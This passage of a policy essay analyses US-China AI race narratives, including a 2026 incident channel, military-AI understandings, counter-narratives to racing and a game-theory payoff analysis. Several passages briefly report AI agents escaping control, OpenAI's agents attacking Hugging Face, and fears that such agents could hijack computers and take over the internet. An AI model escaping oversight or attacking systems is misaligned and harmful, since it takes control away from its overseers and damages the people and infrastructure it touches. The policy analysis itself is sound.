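At the second summit, in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Super intelligence, or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI, and here it did not mean AI that surpasses people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports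 that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's English text refers throughout to AI, as can be seen in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets it beside the American text. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers throughout to AI.

Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

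At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed military AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", a narrower promise that would allow automatic air defences, for instance, and perhaps much else, depending on what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

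None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, how much computing power it may use, or what it may release. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would come closer to affecting the pace of development.

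Most of the signs of a self-sustaining spiral between the United States and China have not appeared. In such a spiral, each new restriction would make the other side less willing to talk, labs would become more secretive, and Beijing would buy all the foreign chips it could get and gather them under state control. Yet Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions.

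But governments can talk and race at the same time. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and the largest Soviet missile build-up of the decade came afterwards. When Bessent described the understanding on military AI, he said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So the agreements are modest evidence against a spiral in which each side sees only hostility in the other, but almost no evidence that either side has slowed down.

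The incident channel could be useful even if a race continues. Xiao worries that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack and act so fast that there is little time to find out which it was. The escapes by American models in the summer of 2026 make this concern plausible. As long as neither government wanted an accidental war, one could warn the other that a system had escaped, even if they trusted each other on nothing else.

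## Which counter-narratives could slow a race

Two governments could use an incident channel and still believe they were in a race. A counter-narrative is a competing story meant to change that belief and give its hearers less reason to race. In the game described earlier, it can lower p (the chance that the rival will race), shrink the prize for winning, or raise c (the danger of racing). A proposal to slow down together can also lower p, and if it includes inspections and penalties, it changes what each side would gain by cheating.

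Little direct evidence shows which counter-narrative works best. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, one warning of catastrophe reduced support for military AI and a very similar one did not. The case for each counter-narrative therefore depends mostly on its logic and on what happened when people tried it.

### "The rival is not running"

If Americans are hurrying because they wrongly think China is, the easiest remedy is to correct the mistake. Transformer points out that China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries benefited from at once. Two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a physical body, so they have less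 reason to expect that building larger language models will lead to it.

This story requires no sacrifice from Americans and no cooperation from China. But it describes only the present, and Beijing could change course. If American intelligence agencies found a secret Chinese programme, the people who had said there was none would lose the argument and probably much of their influence over what came next.

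Even if the story is true, it may not slow anyone down. An official who wants permanent dominance may welcome it as a sign that the race will be easy to win. Announcing that a rival is behind may also give the rival a reason to hurry, as the Gilpatric speech showed.

A more durable version would specify what evidence would prove it wrong. Its supporters could say that they see no Chinese race to AGI now, but would change their minds if Beijing gathered its best chips and researchers into one project or stopped its labs from publishing their models. This is less reassuring, but finding such evidence later would not discredit them.

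### "There is no finish line"

Someone who is sure China is racing might still slow down if coming second would do little harm. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the contest is spreading across several areas, including the best models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in factories and weapons, and that a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, yet China could do better at selling cheap models abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects a long competition without a clear winner, and says the two countries will also have to manage shared dangers.

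Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, a country that got the best model three months early would still be learning how to use it when its rival caught up.

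They also observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the companies' belief that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Such critics may frighten people about AI while reinforcing the belief that the prize is enormous.

The idea that there is no finish line becomes less convincing if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. When the second lab reaches the same point three months later, the first will have made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old rate. That gap in ability could be large enough to matter in a war.

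AI may have begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but say that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models. Anyone who offers this counter-narrative now has to keep up with such results, because an argument that was strong in 2025 could fail within a year.

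A lead might matter even without self-improving AI. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. But Späth also finds that freely available models keep catching up with the best ones within months, which is hard to reconcile with a single permanent winner.

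The history of the atomic bomb offers evidence both for and against the importance of being first. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who thinks Chinese labs would soon follow an American superintelligence, much as other countries followed America in building the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, replies that being first mattered greatly during the Second World War, but that coming second or third mattered less in the Cold War. The value of a lead may therefore depend on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival.

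Denying that the AI race has a finish line won't necessarily make anyone relax. Wang wants America to "win the AI future" by generating more electricity and reviving its factories. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, and an anxious official could treat each one as a reason to hurry. Denying a finish line does more to discourage reckless haste, because skipping a month of safety tests gains very little if the competition will last for decades.

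### "Whoever wins, AI wins"

Some researchers say the winner of the AI race might be the AI, in response to President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, say officials often ask them which country is ahead. They reply that "Artificial intelligence is winning" and that nobody is ready for what it will bring.

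This raises c, the danger that a state or company runs by racing. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and said he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Real incidents seem to persuade companies better than predictions do. OpenAI had heard warnings for years about losing control of AI, but it stopped training its most capable models after its own agents escaped.

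Warnings about how powerful AI could become can also make people want to build it first. A safety researcher may see an AI that could seize the internet as a reason to stop, while a general may see it as a weapon the other side must not get first. The warning slows the general down only if it also convinces him that nobody could reliably control the AI.

The effect of a warning about AI also depends on whose AI people fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers work and how well society governs them. That is reasonable, but every developer can conclude from it that the danger comes from somebody else. Losing to a careless rival then looks worse, which gives developers a reason to hurry.

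Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) argues that Amodei's September essay contradicts itself, because it warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of governments. The criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and could dominate democracies if they kept it. Still, the essay gives American readers two reasons to fear a Chinese lead, and they may remember those better than the reasons to fear an American one.

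This story also seems to conflict with the claim that there is no finish line, because it makes AI sound more powerful, while that claim makes AI sound less decisive. Both could be true if advanced AI can do great damage but is hard to turn into lasting dominance. Anyone who tells both stories needs to explain this, or a sceptical official will conclude only that critics of the race can't agree on how powerful AI will be.

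### "Slow down together, with checks"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By mid-September it had nearly 1,400, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab.

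John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because a lab that would like to slow down may keep going if it doesn't know that its rivals would like to slow down too. Labs can easily learn this about each other from a public list of signatories from competing companies.

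But the statement also repeats part of the race narrative, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a personal comment beside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI paused some of its own training. The pause was short and followed a serious failure, so Gao may be right about longer pauses. Even so, people who want restraint can discourage it by saying that nobody will slow down alone.

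In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use extra time well.

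The plan still assumes a race with China. Shultz (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and would protect that lead by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. But if Graylin's estimate of a two-to-three-month lead is about right, American companies could use up all of it and gain only a small part of that time. The lead could be longer if American labs have much better unreleased models. Otherwise, Amodei needs a wider lead or a Chinese slowdown, and the measures meant to widen the lead make a Chinese slowdown harder to negotiate.

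In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and admit evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks such a freeze is very unlikely.

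Amodei also offers a version of competition that wouldn't require a treaty, a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be seen as responsible. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. The evidence is his own account, and he admits that the method works best for the leading company, while being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

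On 30 November 2026 the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The United States and China, the main competitors, both belong to the G20, so they could publicly make some shared commitments without either having to invite the other. This might change what they expect of each other, but the announced subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

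### Distrusted messengers

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone down could protect the company in front, so rivals have reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere.

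Others distrusted Amodei for opposite reasons. Shultz accused him of trying to start an AI cold war. Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) called slowing down self-sabotage. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fear-mongering. Amodei probably needed to sound tough on China for Washington to listen, but that made his proposal harder for Beijing to accept.

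In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that China was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

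Yet that same month the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. He later did much of the public explaining of what the two countries had agreed. Such talks had looked naive when Sanders proposed them, but were acceptable with a member of Trump's cabinet in charge. This was partly because Bessent, unlike Sanders, insisted on keeping America's lead. But people also accept restraint more easily from someone who isn't known for being soft on the rival.

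American critics of the race narrative can become easier to dismiss when Chinese state media agree with them. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that race narratives can become "performative", because each side speeds up if it assumes that the other will exploit any restraint. Paraná grants that the rivalry is real. American and British critics make almost the same argument, so their opponents can accuse them of repeating Chinese propaganda.

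A source with a stake in a claim gives weak evidence for it, but that doesn't make the claim false. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing, and that a Chinese state magazine would deny it 90 per cent of the time if China were not racing and 80 per cent of the time if it were. After reading such a denial, the official should put the chance at about 47 per cent. If the denial came instead from an independent inspector, who would make it 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent when it was false, the official should lower the estimate to 10 per cent. The magazine article should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction, and people who reject an argument because Beijing has printed it are letting Beijing decide what they believe.

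### When words are enough

A statement can be enough when neither side would gain much by breaking its word, or when a broken promise would do little harm. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, so each has a reason to use an incident channel honestly. President Nixon could renounce biological weapons without inspecting the Soviet Union because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which shows the limits of such promises.

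A company or government may also be able to correct its own mistakes with words alone. An agency that has exaggerated a rival's progress can publish a better estimate without the rival's cooperation. A company can decide to keep a safety test that takes two days, whatever China does.

When each side prefers restraint but would suffer badly if the other cheated, both need a way to check that the other is complying, because frightened governments can't rely on promises, even honest ones. Checks won't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing even if it knows the other is being careful. An agreement would then also need penalties large enough to remove that gain, or rewards for keeping to it.

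These tools are still at an early stage. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say that companies first have to agree on what to limit. The limit might apply to models' abilities, the computing power that goes into them, or the share of a company's resources spent on new systems. Inspectors could then check compliance, but researchers don't yet know which claims can be verified.

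Governments would have to take part as well. Leicht thinks the world could face almost as much risk as before if even one major developer refused to slow down. American companies that agreed to slow down together might also face action under competition law. By mid-September, Trump had shown no interest in helping and Beijing had rejected the idea. Singer thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Research on verification is a sensible early step because governments can develop the tools before they agree to use them.

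### If the rival really is racing

Any of these counter-narratives could be dangerous if it is wrong. American labs might slow down because they have heard that nobody is racing, when a Chinese lab is in fact a few months from AI that can improve itself. By the time the American labs learned the truth, they might be unable to catch up. China would then decide how carefully to build the most powerful systems, and American safety rules would apply only to weaker ones. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and could militarily dominate democracies even if nothing went wrong.

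AI already gives armies advantages. Späth reports that in tests a 20-person team using the Pentagon's Maven system chose targets as quickly and efficiently as a 2,000-person team had during the invasion of Iraq. Falling behind could therefore hurt a country even if nobody built superintelligence.

America could also lose influence. Leavy argues that it can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by giving away the models on which everyone else builds. He cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months as evidence that China already leads in the second contest. He fears that if rules require every model to be tested before release and to have an owner who can withdraw it if it is faulty, American companies will be unable to publish models that anyone can copy and change.

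False reassurance could cause a worse race later if the truth came as a shock, as the first Soviet atomic test did. Officials who had slowed down on bad advice would probably listen less to the next person who urged caution.

These are good reasons not to tell governments that they have nothing to fear from China, and not to stop work for a year on the basis of a promise, but they are weaker reasons to avoid every delay. Bauschard asks which abilities a lead would cover, how long it would last, and whether the other side could defend itself. A country that needs better defences against drones can build them without rushing the release of a chatbot. Shultz doubts that American companies are as careful as Amodei says, given how often their models have misbehaved. If they aren't, an American victory would offer less protection.

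Triolo's warning about Taiwan suggests that a very large American lead would also be dangerous. Even if it made Americans feel safe, it could convince Chinese leaders that they have little time left to act.

### Two ways to be wrong

In the payoff table from the discussion of game theory, a state that is falsely reassured and stays careful while its rival races gets 0, when it could have had 2 by racing. A state that races on a false alarm gets 3 instead of 4 if its rival stays careful, which is a smaller loss. But if the rival notices and races too, both get 2, and the false alarm loses the state as much as false reassurance would. Racing is then the better choice only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the rival would have raced anyway, compared with one third if the rival would not react.

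The answer changes if falling behind would be a disaster. If being careful against a racing rival is worth −20, racing is the better choice once the chance that the rival will race passes 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. A government with that fear would need to be nearly certain that a calming story was true before acting on it.

If early warning of a racing rival would let the government speed up in time to end with 1 instead of −20, it should be careful unless the chance that the rival will race is above two thirds. The governments most afraid of falling behind therefore have the most to gain from good monitoring, including spying, although they may be the least willing to let inspectors into their own labs. The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if AI improves itself so fast that a warning comes too late.

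Labs have reason to keep any early slowdown short and easy to reverse. A lab that delays a release for a month can usually resume work if it learns that a rival is racing, and it will have lost about a month. If it instead releases a model that escapes, it may be unable to undo the damage. But if a month's lead could become permanent, even a short delay would be a serious gamble unless the lab could verify that its rival was holding back too.
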